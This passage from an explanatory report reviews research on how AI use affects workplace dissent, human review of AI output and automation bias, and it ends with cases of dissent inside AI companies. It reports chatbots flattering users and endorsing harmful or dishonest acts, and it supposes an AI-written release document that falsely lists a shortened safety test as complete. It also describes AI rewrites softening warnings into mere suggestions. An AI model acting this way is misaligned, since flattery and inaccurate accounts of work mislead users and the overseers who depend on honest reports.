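The clearest difference is in the number of advertisements. People in human pairs submitted 3.9 each on average, so an extra 0.42 is a gain of about a tenth. With an agent, the gain disappeared. The differences in the ratings are tiny. These too are correlations, and pairs who were already working well may have had more time to chat. Sending friendly messages is also not the same as being agreeable. In the March 2025 version of the paper, agreeable people sent fewer messages.

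If sociable behaviour loses some of its value, it will probably lose it first for people whose results are easy to measure, such as programmers. Managers and reviewers still have to persuade other people. So does anyone who wants a promotion, because the person who decides usually has to work with them afterwards. Some of the people interviewed by Choudhuri and colleagues expect employees to get used to AI systems that agree with them. If that happens, employees might become less patient with blunt colleagues.

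More disagreeable specialists would not necessarily improve oversight either. They might argue more in meetings, where agreeable people seem most likely to hold back. But someone who can work without colleagues sees less of what those colleagues do, and so has fewer chances to object.

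## Experiments and surveys: does working with AI make people quieter?

Employees who rely heavily on AI report speaking up slightly more than their colleagues do. But the studies that found this asked mainly about suggestions (promotive voice). None of them separately measured warnings (prohibitive voice), which matter more for oversight. The evidence that AI leads people to withhold information comes mostly from surveys about job insecurity, in which people withhold know-how or hide their own use of AI. Experiments with flattering chatbots also raise the possibility that employees will keep objecting but their managers will become harder to persuade.

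### AI as an alternative to the boss

Employees need their boss for information, feedback and help with decisions, which gives the boss power over them. The sociologist Richard Emerson argued in 1962 that one person has power over another to the extent that the other needs something from them and cannot easily get it elsewhere. An AI assistant gives employees another source of information, feedback and help. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Positive Effects of Employee AI Dependence on Voice Behavior*, reasoned that employees who can turn to AI for guidance will feel more powerful in relation to their boss, and so will risk speaking up more often. The engineer with the shortened safety test, for example, might once have needed the team lead to explain how much data a release requires. With an AI assistant, the engineer can work out the argument without the lead's help and has less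 to lose by annoying the lead.

In their first experiment, 172 American employees imagined advising a client on a new lemonade business. Half received recommendations from an algorithm, which sometimes flagged a poor choice, and the other half worked alone. Everyone then wrote an explanation to persuade a supervisor to adopt their proposal, and rated how much influence they felt they had over their supervisor. The people with the algorithm averaged 3.49 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.28 for those who worked alone.

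The second experiment repeated this with 165 Chinese employees and found a similar difference (3.78 against 3.54). Liu and colleagues report an F statistic (the variation between groups relative to the variation within them) of 3.14 and a p-value below 0.001. These figures do not match, because an F of 3.14 with that many people gives a p-value of about 0.08. The published averages and standard deviations imply an F of about 6.1 and a p-value of about 0.01. The difference is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than reported. The people who had worked with the algorithm also said they would speak up more, by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale.

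The comparison groups in both experiments had no help, so a knowledgeable colleague or a good handbook might have had the same effect as the algorithm.

Liu and colleagues also surveyed 218 American and 285 Chinese employees about their real jobs. In the American survey, each extra point of dependence on AI went with 0.11 more points of perceived power, and each extra point of power went with 0.36 more points of voice. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect of dependence on voice:

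$$0.11 \times 0.36 \approx 0.04$$

The Chinese survey gave the same result. All the scales ran from one to five, so moving from the lowest possible dependence to the highest would add only about 0.16 points of voice by this route. The overall correlation between dependence and voice was 0.12 in one survey and 0.08 in the other. Neither is distinguishable from zero by itself, but the pooled correlation of about 0.10 barely is. At that strength, someone who depends on AI more than average has about a 53% chance of speaking up more than average. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already feel influential may be freer to adopt new tools.

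Whether AI helps or harms employees may depend on their managers. Americans whose managers gave a lot of coaching (guidance and feedback) felt more powerful the more they depended on AI, while those whose managers gave little felt less powerful (−0.16 per point). Liu and colleagues suggest that AI can only replace help that a manager gives, and that relying on AI may further reduce contact with a manager who is already distant. If so, AI would make the people who probably already find it hardest to raise a problem feel less powerful. But in the Chinese survey the figure for low coaching was close to zero (−0.04), so the negative link needs to be replicated.

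The biggest limitation for oversight is the measure of voice, which was participants' own ratings on three questions, such as how often they suggest new policies and procedures. Someone could do that every week without ever warning that a test was too short. A chatbot can produce five ideas for better test reports in a minute, but it can't point out that this test stopped on day four unless someone gives it the log. Still, feeling more powerful ought to reduce fear, and Liang and colleagues found that psychological safety was the best predictor of later warnings. An experiment that counted warnings separately could show whether AI helps with those too.

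### Lighter workloads and algorithmic bosses

Less busy people may have more time to raise problems. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Will Employee–AI Collaboration Enhance Employees’ Proactive Behavior?*, surveyed 412 employees of Chinese companies twice, two weeks apart. Those who worked more closely with AI reported lighter workloads (a correlation of −0.21) and more proactive behaviour (0.28), such as coming up with new ideas for their core tasks. However, the correlations imply that lighter workloads account for only about a sixth of the link between AI and proactive behaviour. Much of the rest may exist because enterprising people both try new tools and propose new ideas. This survey too asked about ideas, not warnings. Spare time would help an engineer write up a concern if the employer did not fill it with more work.

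Some employees may find it easier to speak up to a machine. In *Voice to algorithmic leader instead of human leaders*, Wang, Sun and colleagues asked 186 people in China to imagine having a complaint at work. In one scenario, a factory worker thinks the boss's work process is unclear and inefficient. Some participants were told the boss was a human team leader, and others that it was an algorithm with the same control over tasks, appraisals and pay. Willingness to speak up averaged 7.13 out of 9 with the algorithm and 6.70 with the human. In a second study, people were again more willing to speak up to the algorithm when the problem was an uneven division of work, but not when it was conflict among colleagues.

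Wang and colleagues argue that people see algorithms as fairer and so feel safer with them. A human boss may wonder why an employee is complaining or feel insulted, while people expect an algorithm to consider only the complaint. These scenarios are closer to dissent than the lemonade task because the employee is criticising the boss's own plan. But the imaginary boss had just asked for criticism, and as with the hospital scenario, people may overstate how readily they would speak up.

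The preference for algorithms may not hold in a real company, where managers can read what employees tell the software. And a warning to an algorithm only helps if the algorithm can act on it or passes it to someone who can. An engineer may tell an automated project manager about the four-day test without any person hearing about it.

### Job insecurity and what people hide

Employees who think AI may replace them have a reason to guard whatever makes them hard to replace. Researchers have mostly looked for this by studying knowledge hiding, which means deliberately withholding knowledge a colleague has asked for. *When robot knocks, knowledge locks* describes knowledge hiding as a way for employees to protect their own interests when AI seems to threaten their prospects.

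*From Synergy to Strain* surveyed 348 employees of Chinese technology, finance and manufacturing firms three times in June 2025. Employees who collaborated more closely with AI reported more job insecurity (0.33), and those who felt less secure reported more knowledge hiding (0.30). The indirect effect of collaboration on hiding was 0.06, about as small as the positive effect on voice that Liu and colleagues found. The study's finding that this effect was weaker among people who trusted AI is doubtful, because the figures for people with low trust (0.28) and high trust (0.13) are both far above the overall figure, which is hard to explain.

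*The effects of generative AI usage on employee knowledge behavior*, a survey of 428 employees in Shanghai, suggests that using generative AI can encourage people both to share knowledge and to hide it. People who used it more reported much more sharing (0.34) and slightly more hiding (0.10). They also felt less secure in their jobs, which went with hiding, and more capable, which went with sharing. The two indirect effects were about equal and cancelled out. The measures of sharing and hiding are not fully comparable, because a sample question on sharing is about what colleagues in the team do, while one on hiding requires people to admit their own reluctance. AI use also went with more insecurity where managers often compared colleagues' results.

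Hiding knowledge is different from keeping quiet about danger. An engineer may refuse to teach a colleague how to read the test logs and still report the shortened test. Employees who fear for their jobs might even warn more, to show that the company needs them. The more obvious risk is that they avoid annoying whoever decides on redundancies, but none of these surveys measured that. Knowledge hiding could still weaken oversight by leaving fewer people able to spot a problem. If only one engineer knows what the log of a finished test looks like, nobody else can tell from the log that the test was shortened.

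Some employees also hide their use of AI. Mizrak and Karakaya (2026), in *Why Hide AI Use?*, surveyed 635 marketing employees who used AI in their work. Concealment correlated with fear of looking less creative (0.58), fear of being judged badly (0.56) and job insecurity (0.51). It was less common among people who trusted their managers, felt safe discussing AI and had clear rules about it. These correlations are much larger than the others in this section, partly because the questions overlap. The scale for fear of judgment measured whether respondents expected others to think less of them for disclosing AI use, which is close to measuring whether they would like to hide it. The fear has some basis, since Choudhuri and colleagues cite studies in which disclosing AI use reduced trust in the person and led others to see them as less competent.

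Hiding AI use is a form of silence. *Hidden Generative AI Use in Consulting* points out that the person conceals how the work was produced, while the work itself is in plain view. Suppose the team lead had an AI system write the release document, and the system listed the test as complete because the plan called for two weeks. A reviewer who knew that AI had written the document would have more reason to compare it with the log than one who thought the lead had written it from memory. An employer that requires staff to use AI removes one motive for hiding it, but not the fear of seeming replaceable.

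### Flattered employees and flattered managers

Chatbots that agree too readily could change how people argue with each other. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues first compared advice from 11 AI models with advice from people. The models affirmed what users had done or planned 49% more often than people did. In a set of disputes where an online community had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models sided with the user 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of a list of harmful or dishonest acts, such as submitting work with a former supervisor's signature pasted onto it.

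Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In each experiment, some participants received AI-written answers that took their side in a conflict, and others received answers that did not. The table shows how the first group differed from the second.

| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or a machine-like reply | 804 | +62% | −28% |
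| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Eight-round chat about a real conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Flattered participants also wrote less conciliatory messages. Half of them apologised or admitted fault to the other person, compared with three quarters of participants who weren't flattered. Neither a warm tone nor the belief that a human had written the reply made a significant difference to people's judgments. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may partly explain their effect.

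At work, this could make an employee more stubborn. Suppose the engineer describes the four-day test to a chatbot and asks whether the lead was wrong to stop it. If the chatbot agrees, the engineer may press the objection for longer, which is good for oversight if the engineer is right. But a sycophantic chatbot would give the same encouragement to an engineer who had misread the log. Either engineer would also have thought less about the lead's reasons, and so would probably argue less persuasively. A manager who has heard several confident but mistaken objections may pay less attention to the next one.

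The lead can consult a chatbot too. If it praises the decision to stop early, the lead may become surer of that decision and less willing to reopen it when the engineer objects. The effects on the engineer and the lead need not cancel out. In the earlier example of ten witnesses and a single manager, if flattery raised each witness's chance of objecting from 20% to 25% and lowered the manager's chance of accepting the objection from 25% to 20%, the chance of at least one objection would rise from 89% to 94%, but the chance of a correction would fall from 22% to 19%. With many witnesses, somebody usually objects anyway, so making the manager less receptive matters more than making each witness more likely to object. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has tested either effect at work.

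It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from flattery. The less flattering answers in the experiments disapproved of what the user had done, so they may have made people humbler than they would have been without any AI. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in a test with 1,099 people. After a single conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral condition because people often took neutral answers as approval. If they are right, neutral chatbots may have some of the same effect as flattering ones.

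*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included people who used no AI, and its results are more reassuring. Each of 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing money, forecasting share prices and judging public policies. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. Even the ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a user's leaning than against it, yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Extra sycophancy weakened this effect but did not drive people further apart than they were without AI. Of 249 researchers who predicted the results, 82% had expected the chatbot to drive people apart.

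Conlon and Schwardmann think users learn something from the chatbot and discount the flattery they have come to expect. A lead who asked about the four-day test might therefore learn a good reason to run the full two weeks. But talking to the chatbot also made participants more confident that they had decided well. The lead might make better decisions on average and still be harder to talk out of a bad one. The experiment did not test this, because no participant had to respond to a subordinate's objection.

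The convergence could reduce dissent without anyone being afraid to speak. If the engineer and the lead both consult AI and their views move closer together, they have less to argue about. This helps when the AI supplies a fact that one of them lacked, and answers did become more accurate in tasks that had a correct answer, but it does harm when the engineer's original view was right. A team whose members all consult the same model might also lose some of the benefit that Nemeth found in sincere dissent.

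A chatbot might also satisfy the urge to complain. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 people discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot and then thought about raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those with the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough. The difference was 0.26 standard deviations, which means a random member of this group had about a 57% chance of feeling this more strongly than a random member of the other. They also expected to need slightly more effort to make the other person understand. An engineer who has complained to a chatbot all evening may likewise feel less need to see the lead in the morning. However, sympathy can be most of what someone wants from a friend, while the engineer still needs someone at the company to act before the safety test is finished.

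### Objections drafted by AI

People now use AI to help write many of the messages in which they disagree. Canadian HR Reporter's *'We're becoming statistically boring'* describes a June 2026 survey of American workers by the company Omni Calculator. In the survey, 37% said they used AI to soften or rephrase their tone, and 38% said they used it to answer awkward or difficult messages.

Early research looked at "smart replies", the short ready-made answers that email and messaging programs offer. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) describes a 2020 study by Hohenstein and Jung, in which smart replies changed how people wrote and increased their trust in each other, possibly because the suggestions contained more positive emotional language. If a program offers "Sounds good!" and nothing like "I disagree", objecting takes more effort than agreeing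 because people have to write the objection themselves.

Newer models draft whole messages, and their effect on tone is less consistent. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared how people and language models revised argumentative essays. People's own revisions barely changed the emotional content. The models increased positive language by 37% to 54%, even where the original was critical or sceptical, but they also increased negative language by 24% to 38%. *CLEAR* (2025) tested an older model, Llama 3.1, on improving people's arguments. Nearly half of the texts became more negative and about a quarter became more positive. Sentiment measures don't show whether a reader would still notice the criticism.

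Readers' own judgments are more informative. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political questions and then edited an AI-written version until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 readers rated both versions without knowing which was which. On a scale of 0 to 100, AI made writers seem friendlier (+4.5), more optimistic (+9.6) and less angry (−3.7). It also made them seem more confident (+7.8) and more extreme in their opinions (+4.5), so the friendlier tone did not make them seem less firm.

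That combination could be excellent for a warning. An AI system might have removed the accusation from Rodney Rocha's unsent email about the shuttle Columbia but kept the request, giving him a version he was willing to send. In another study by Röttger and colleagues, readers trusted AI-assisted writers more, and found AI-written text more persuasive, when the AI had done more to distort how the writer came across.

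The same distortion makes it harder to tell how worried someone is. AI made the least confident writers seem about 18 points more confident, but added less than 3 points for the most confident. A manager who receives five equally calm and assured messages cannot tell which engineer has checked the log and which is guessing. In the Omni Calculator survey, 37% of the youngest workers said they feel unsure what a colleague really thinks when they can tell the colleague used AI.

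Writers could correct such distortions, but participants changed the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and warning them about distortion did not make them edit more. Most disliked the idea of AI making their politics seem more extreme. A short instruction telling the model to preserve their position did not solve the problem. These participants were giving political opinions to strangers and had not asked the AI to be diplomatic. An employee nervous about a manager's reaction may well ask for that, and the result could be much milder.

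An AI that softens a message too much can turn a warning into a suggestion. For example, an engineer might write that four days of data cannot support a release, and the AI might change this to say that a longer test may be worth considering next time. The lead can then thank the engineer for the idea and release the model anyway. The engineer may even come to agree with the milder version. *Reactive Writers* (2026) cites experiments in which biased writing assistants changed both the opinions people expressed in their text and their later attitudes.

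## Studies of human reviewers: who overrules the machine?

Many deployers rely on a human reviewer to catch an AI system's mistakes. The reviewer sees an output, such as a suggested diagnosis or a loan decision, and can accept, change or reject it, or escalate it to someone with more authority. In the case of the shortened safety test, the reviewer might receive an AI-written release document that lists the test as complete. The reviewer can accept the document with one click, but to reject it, they must first suspect that something is wrong and then open the log.

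### What EU law asks of reviewers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that reviewers can understand its limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override or ignore that output, and stop the system. Reviewers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias (over-reliance on the system's output). For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation using the system acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

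These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act*, updated in October 2026, attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. The rules for hiring, credit and the other uses listed in the Act's Annex III now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028. Until then, reviewers in the EU mostly depend on older law, such as the data protection right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing.

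Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers. Under Article 14, the provider has to make it possible for reviewers to be aware of the bias, but the deployer decides how many cases a reviewer must get through in a day. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. A generous reading of "support" would include enough time, but neither article mentions quotas or protects a reviewer whose manager thinks they reject too much.

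Knowing that an AI can be wrong may do little on its own to stop people from following its bad advice. In an experiment described in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people judged whether images contained more dark or light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice on one kind of image. People without AI advice misjudged 4% of those images, people with it misjudged 35%, and people who were also warned that the AI could be wrong misjudged 32%. The warning seemed to help more in a second phase, where the error rates were 15% with the warning and 24% without it.

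Longer training does not make people immune either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

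### How often reviewers accept wrong output

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an influential later experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, and inexperienced readers' from 80% to 20%. Newer studies are more encouraging about human review, partly because some had people make their own decision before seeing the AI's answer.

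*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with the sources it cited, judged whether each source supported the answer, and gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones.

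In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept the right answer in 31 (65%) of these cases. They kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no source supporting the AI, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought they saw one. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the sources at random, so the wrong answers that seemed supported may also have been more plausible. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who hopes citations will make AI output easy to check. For example, an AI-written release document could link the words "test complete" to the plan for a two-week test, and a hurried reviewer might take the plan as proof that the test ran for two weeks.

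Two studies of pathologists' work found much lower rates. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI advice. Their estimates moved from the right side of a clinical threshold to the wrong side in 38 of 560 AI-assisted assessments (about 7%). Time pressure did not change how often this happened, but it made the resulting errors larger. These figures are descriptive and come from a reduced sample, so they are only weak evidence that hurried reviewers are no more likely to follow wrong advice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 0.6% of observations, and people clearly adopted an AI error in 0.2%.

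Much of the gap between 35% and 0.2% comes from different denominators. The pathology studies counted all assessments, including the many in which the AI was right and so could not mislead anyone. The dermatology figure counts only cases in which the AI was wrong and the physician had been right. Divided by all 736 decisions, the same 17 failures come to 2.3%. A deployer should care about both figures, because the share of all decisions that fail determines how much harm people suffer today, and the share of wrong outputs that get through shows how much protection the reviewer would give if the AI got worse.

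In hiring, reviewers may be unable to see the AI's error. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 Americans screen applicants for 16 occupations. They had four minutes per round to pick three of five applicants. Two applicants were white, two were from one other racial group, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was unqualified, as a check on attention. With no AI advice, or with balanced advice, people chose both groups at about the same rate. When a simulated AI recommended only white applicants for well-paid jobs, people favoured white applicants about 90% of the time. When it recommended only non-white applicants, people favoured them by about the same margin.

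The applicants in that experiment were equally good, so no single choice was clearly a mistake, and the bias was visible only across many decisions. Even an independent-minded reviewer has little to object to when checking one shortlist, and anyone who could see the pattern across a thousand shortlists may not be reviewing any of them. This resembles a witness effect.

Professionals with money at stake followed AI much less. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany to choose between applicants in 12 pairs, and paid them according to how well a chosen applicant had done on a task. Some had advice from an AI system that ignored gender and nationality, others from one that favoured men and Germans, and the researchers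 told them so. Even when the AI rated one applicant much higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one, and most would have earned more by always following the AI's advice, whichever system they had.

The result was better in child protection, where workers and an algorithm corrected some of each other's errors. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a randomised field experiment in which workers used an algorithm's risk scores to help decide which families to investigate. The algorithm made workers less likely to investigate Black children, particularly those it scored as low risk. The workers prevented some investigations of Hispanic children that the algorithm alone would have caused.

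Outside experiments, many people who use AI at work have no assigned reviewer, so any checking is left to them. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Of the employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. The 66% is a share of people, so it could include someone who checks every contract but once sent a lunch invitation unchecked. Still, the survey suggests that unchecked use is common enough for a deployer to expect it.

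### Does personality predict who overrules AI?

In the hiring experiment, previous experience of hiring did not help predict who followed the AI's biased advice, and neither did familiarity with AI, explicit beliefs about race and status, or scores on a test of unconscious associations. People who rated the advice as good or important made more biased choices. But even those who called it poor were 44.6% less likely to favour white applicants for well-paid jobs when the AI recommended only non-white applicants. Wilson and colleagues did not measure agreeableness or need for cognition (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking), so the experiment does not show whether either trait matters.

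They do cite earlier work in which recruiters' extraversion and self-confidence influenced how much they trusted AI recommendations, and other work in which people's general tendency to trust influenced how much they relied on AI. But people can distrust a system's output and still accept it. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations than in correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. They may have sensed a problem without being able to identify it. An employer who screened for sceptical people might therefore get reviewers who express more doubt but accept nearly as many recommendations.

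Profession and task may matter more than temperament. The nurse study contrasts its results with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, which found that 223 dermatologists relied little on AI when classifying images. Dermatologists look at skin every day and can check the AI's answer against their own opinion, whereas a nurse reading a short written case may have nothing else to go on.

### When more overruling helps

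Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and 5% of them are wrong. A strict reviewer catches 60% of the errors and a lenient one catches 30%. The strict reviewer probably also rejects more of the correct decisions, say 10% compared with the lenient reviewer's 2%.

| | Strict reviewer | Lenient reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions caught | 30 | 15 |
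| Wrong decisions missed | 20 | 35 |
| Correct decisions rejected (false alarms) | 95 | 19 |
| All rejections | 125 | 34 |

The strict reviewer catches 15 more errors and raises 76 more false alarms, or about five for each extra error caught. If a colleague spends 20 minutes rechecking each rejected decision and always gets it right, the extra rechecks take about 30 hours, or two hours per extra error caught, and each extra false alarm makes one more applicant wait. Two hours is worth spending to correct an error that would have wrongly denied a family a mortgage, but if the error would have put a customer on the wrong mailing list, the extra dissent mostly adds delay.

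More generally, the number of extra false alarms per extra error caught is

$$\frac{(1-e)\,\Delta f}{e\,\Delta h}$$

where $e$ is the share of AI decisions that are wrong, $\Delta h$ is the difference between the reviewers in the share of errors they catch, and $\Delta f$ is the difference in the share of correct decisions they reject. If the AI improves so that only 0.5% of its decisions are wrong, and the reviewers do not change, the ratio rises from about five to 53. The same strictness is then worth much less, unless the errors that remain are much more serious.

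The calculation changes if nobody rechecks the rejections, because rejecting a correct yes-or-no decision then creates a new error. The strict reviewer would leave 115 wrong decisions (20 missed and 95 new) and the lenient one 54, compared with 50 if there were no reviewer. If all errors are equally bad, both reviewers make things worse, the strict one by much more. A reviewer who can escalate doubtful cases to someone with better information is therefore much more useful than one who can only accept or reject.

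*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city who received an algorithm's advice on whether to release defendants before trial. Judges could overrule the algorithm, and often did. To separate skill from leniency, the study compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same share of defendants. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% did no better than a coin toss. On average, the judges' decisions raised the rate at which defendants missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%.

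The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overruled it about as often as their colleagues, and in cases that looked similar on paper, so counting overrides would not have identified them. They had similar experience and political affiliations, although far fewer had worked in law enforcement. They differed from their colleagues in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

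Encouraging all of these judges to disagree more would probably have done harm. In the loan example, there are 19 correct decisions for each wrong one, so a reviewer who rejects decisions at random raises 19 false alarms for every error caught, no matter how many they reject. More disagreement helps when the person has information that the machine lacks, like the engineer who remembers the safety test stopping on day four. Bail is an unusually hard test of this because judges are predicting what people will do and rarely find out whether a defendant they detained would have caused trouble. A reviewer who can check a log to see when a test stopped is much more likely to be right.

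### The manager behind the machine

Rejecting a machine's output should be socially easier than telling a boss they are wrong, because software can't take offence or hold a grudge. In the French game show, agreeable people obeyed a host who stood in front of them and urged them on. Someone who clicks "reject" on a screen faces nothing comparable. If agreeableness mainly keeps people from face-to-face conflict, it should matter less when they review a machine's output than when they speak in a meeting.

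A manager has usually chosen the machine, paid for it or promised savings from it, so a reviewer who rejects a tenth of its output is also providing evidence that the purchase was a mistake. A doctor who wrongly follows the recommendation can point to the system that the hospital told everyone to use, while one who wrongly departs from it has to explain the mistake alone. Over time the recommendation can become the default, so that reviewers need a reason to reject it but not to accept it.

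Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 volunteers from among the participants in the Italian and German experiment, and the answers fit this account. The interviewees saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. When their own idea of fairness conflicted with the company's interests, they put the company first. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Because they volunteered, they may not be typical, but their answers suggest that people sometimes accept AI output out of obedience to the organisation.

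Quotas can penalise good reviewers even if no manager resents them. Suppose that in the loan example, accepting a decision takes two minutes and rejecting one takes ten, because the reviewer must write down a reason. The strict reviewer needs 50 hours for the 1,000 decisions, and the lenient one about 38. To a manager who counts decisions per hour, the lenient reviewer is about a third faster. The 15 extra errors the lenient reviewer let through may take months to surface, if anyone ever finds them. Promoting people for speed would then favour lenient reviewers, whatever their personalities, and give strict ones good reason to accept more.

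An agreeable reviewer might freely reject the machine's outputs but never tell the manager that the quota is too high to allow proper checking. Objecting to the quota carries the usual risks of speaking up to a superior, and it may be more valuable than rejecting an output because it affects every later decision.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding a system should carry "no career cost under a throughput metric". It also proposes that reviewers give a reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, which would remove much of the lenient reviewer's advantage in speed. It further suggests including known errors in training and auditing a sample of the outputs that reviewers accepted, both of which would help a deployer tell a careful reviewer from a fast one. Most organisations already have some reason to look at rejected outputs, since somebody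 has to deal with them, but unless someone samples the accepted ones, nobody learns whether the reviewer read them.

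## Case reports: dissent inside AI companies, 2024 to 2026

Reviewers at companies that use AI mostly have to overrule a machine, while objectors at the companies that develop the models more often have to contradict their own leaders. Many of these objectors have done so in public since 2024. Some signed open letters, some resigned, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, dismissed several.

### The "Right to Warn" and the departures that followed

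Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. A clause in its documents allowed it to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused, expecting to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. After the journalist Kelsey Piper described the terms in Vox, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's shares and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. OpenAI then dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

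In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They said confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns about risks, and asked companies to allow such criticism. The current OpenAI employees all signed anonymously. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and that employees already had an anonymous hotline.

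Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the group for calling the company reckless but offering few details. The criticism is fair because a regulator could not have investigated anything based on the letter alone. But people bound by confidentiality agreements can say that a problem exists much more safely than they can describe it.

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. *OpenAI #8*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses his account, in which the company objected to a safety document he had shared with three outside researchers after checking it for sensitive material. He had also sent the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal.

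Others left by choice. In August 2024 Kokotajlo estimated that nearly half of the roughly 30 OpenAI staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people across most tasks) had left. He told Fortune (2024) that employees who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI faced a "chilling effect", and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what they could publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Miles Brundage, who led a team preparing for AGI, left that October and also complained of tightening limits on publication, according to Fortune (2024).

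Brundage also left because he thought that people often dismiss warnings from inside the industry as hype, and he expected to be more effective at a nonprofit. Hirschman mostly treated exit as a loss of voice, but Brundage expected to gain it by leaving. Steven Adler, another safety researcher, wrote after leaving that he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of development. In the posts quoted by Fortune (2025), he argued that even a company that wanted to be careful would have to speed up because its rivals might cut corners. Even a receptive head of safety at OpenAI could not have resolved that complaint.

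In 2025, a group of former employees joined independent experts in asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. OpenAI later restructured under terms it had negotiated with both offices, and its nonprofit kept control. Many others had opposed the original plan, so the former employees can claim only part of the credit.

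### Letters with a thousand signatures

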